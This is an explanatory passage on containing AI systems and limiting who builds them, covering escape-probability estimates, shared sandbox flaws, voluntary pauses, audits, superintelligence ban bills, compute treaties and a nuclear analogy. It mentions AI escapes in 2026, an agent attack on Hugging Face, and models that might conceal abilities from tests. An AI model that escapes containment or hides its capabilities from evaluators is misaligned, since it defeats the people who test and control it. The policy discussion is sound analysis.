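| Ten developers at 0.1% | 10% |
| Nine developers at 0.1% and one at 10% | 68% |
| Ten developers at 1%, half of it from a flaw they share | 42% |
| Ten developers at 1%, all of it from a flaw they share | 10% |

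Perfect containment at one of ten laboratories barely changes the overall risk. Making all ten laboratories ten times safer reduces it a great deal, but a single careless developer more than cancels the benefit. Containment rules must therefore apply to the developers least inclined to accept them.

Shared flaws are less reassuring than the last two rows suggest. If every laboratory relies on the same faulty sandbox software, they all fail in the same year, so fewer years have an escape. The average is still about one escape per decade, but they come ten at a time, leaving no safe laboratory to help with the response. The calculation also doesn't account for changes over time. A serious but survivable escape would probably make the other developers more careful, while falling costs would bring in new ones.

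### Proposals to limit who builds such systems

#### Voluntary pauses and the White House Accord

A company can decide to wait. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Phillips adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but to check a delay in training they need access to its computers or staff, as METR had at Anthropic.

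On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is in effect, but it is voluntary. An auditor can report a broken promise, but neither the auditor nor a court can make the company keep it.

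Companies that wait risk losing ground to competitors that don't. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this argument on the day of Anthropic's announcement, when they called for shared standards so that cautious developers would not be at a competitive disadvantage. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays a report in which several employees at AI companies worried that their executives would put profit ahead of safety. People who fear concentrated power can also object that the accord leaves some of the world's most powerful companies to supervise themselves.

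#### Mandatory rules and audits

A law could require every developer above a certain size to contain its models, report incidents and admit inspectors. The inspectors could demand logs, run their own tests and stop a training run if the model failed. Unlike a voluntary pause, this would impose the same costs on competitors within one country.

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, by contrast, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers may choose to let US intelligence agencies examine their models before release, the Washington State broadcaster TVW reports. These examinations would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because most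 of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic has proposed a safety bill, but Tom's Hardware says it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and none of the escapes of 2026 seems to have come close to that threshold.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that developers already face enormous civil and criminal liability if their models cause damage. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt them or leave no functioning courts.

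Others fear that regulation would entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers and auditors. Yann LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would exempt small companies, including any with a dangerous new method.

#### Bills to ban superintelligence

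Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and staff. Developers would then need the department's approval. The department could inspect models before release and order dangerous ones disconnected or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to exist.

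The ban depends on defining superintelligence, which is difficult. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, says the ban covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan to disempower humanity. A court might apply this to a truly innovative AI far short of superintelligence, or even to a current model. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities had gone too far. They would also have to test for those abilities, which a model might conceal.

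The pause has a clearer trigger, because the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Standard reports that the department could adjust this figure every year. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip, a training run of that size would take 10,000 chips about a month, and inspectors could find it from purchase records and electricity use. But if algorithms keep getting about three times more efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, about 40 chips will be able to produce the same result in a month five years from now. A new kind of AI, such as the brain-like algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects, could also start well below the threshold.

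Both bills are still in committee. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to revive his bill in January. Democratic leaders have not, as far as is publicly known, adopted the ban as a common position, and Trump could veto it. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that he supports stopping because nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Critics reply that a ban in one country would give the lead to another, particularly China. Libertarians have a different reason to worry, since a government department that approved every powerful system would hold a great deal of power.

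#### International limits on computing power

A treaty could limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, which could answer the objection about rivals. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could register each chip where it is made, track sales and resales, and inspect the data centres that hold the chips. Chips could also report their approximate location. Inspectors might compare a data centre's electricity use with its training records to check what the chips were doing.

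No such treaty exists. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but it does so to preserve its lead, not to limit everyone. The ban bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Even a willing government would worry that a rival was hiding a data centre, or that inspectors were stealing its own secrets. Smaller countries could object that a treaty would permanently reserve the most powerful computers for the states that already had them.

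Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that the United States should aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than make a race or a slowdown the goal. Part of their strategy is to make the systems around AI more resilient. Such preparation doesn't require a rival's agreement and would be useful even if a treaty failed, but it does nothing to prevent a dangerous system from appearing.

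### The comparison with nuclear material

The 20-year sentence in the ban bill resembles the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and supporters of a treaty often cite nuclear inspections as a model. Those inspections rely on physical material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing either takes a large and conspicuous plant. Instruments can detect the material's radiation, although shielding makes this harder. Inspectors can also weigh the material, and if someone steals some, the total won't match the records.

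Stealing a model's weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors would have no missing material to look for, as they would after a theft of nuclear material. The copy emits no radiation, fits on an inexpensive disk, and can be used to make a thousand more copies within a week.

Nuclear secrets have also leaked, but a country that obtains them still has to produce the material for a bomb. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, where engineers spent years building the machines and enriching uranium with them. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Someone who steals an AI model has no comparable work to do, because the developer has already trained it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

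Chips are the better equivalent of uranium, since they are scarce, expensive and made in only a few places. They are harder to police than uranium because they emit nothing distinctive and have countless harmless uses. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed by two-thirds every year, while the minimum amount of uranium for a bomb has not fallen nearly that fast. Inspectors who count chips would be most effective before a large training run begins. Once the resulting model's weights are public, they could at most limit how many copies run at once.
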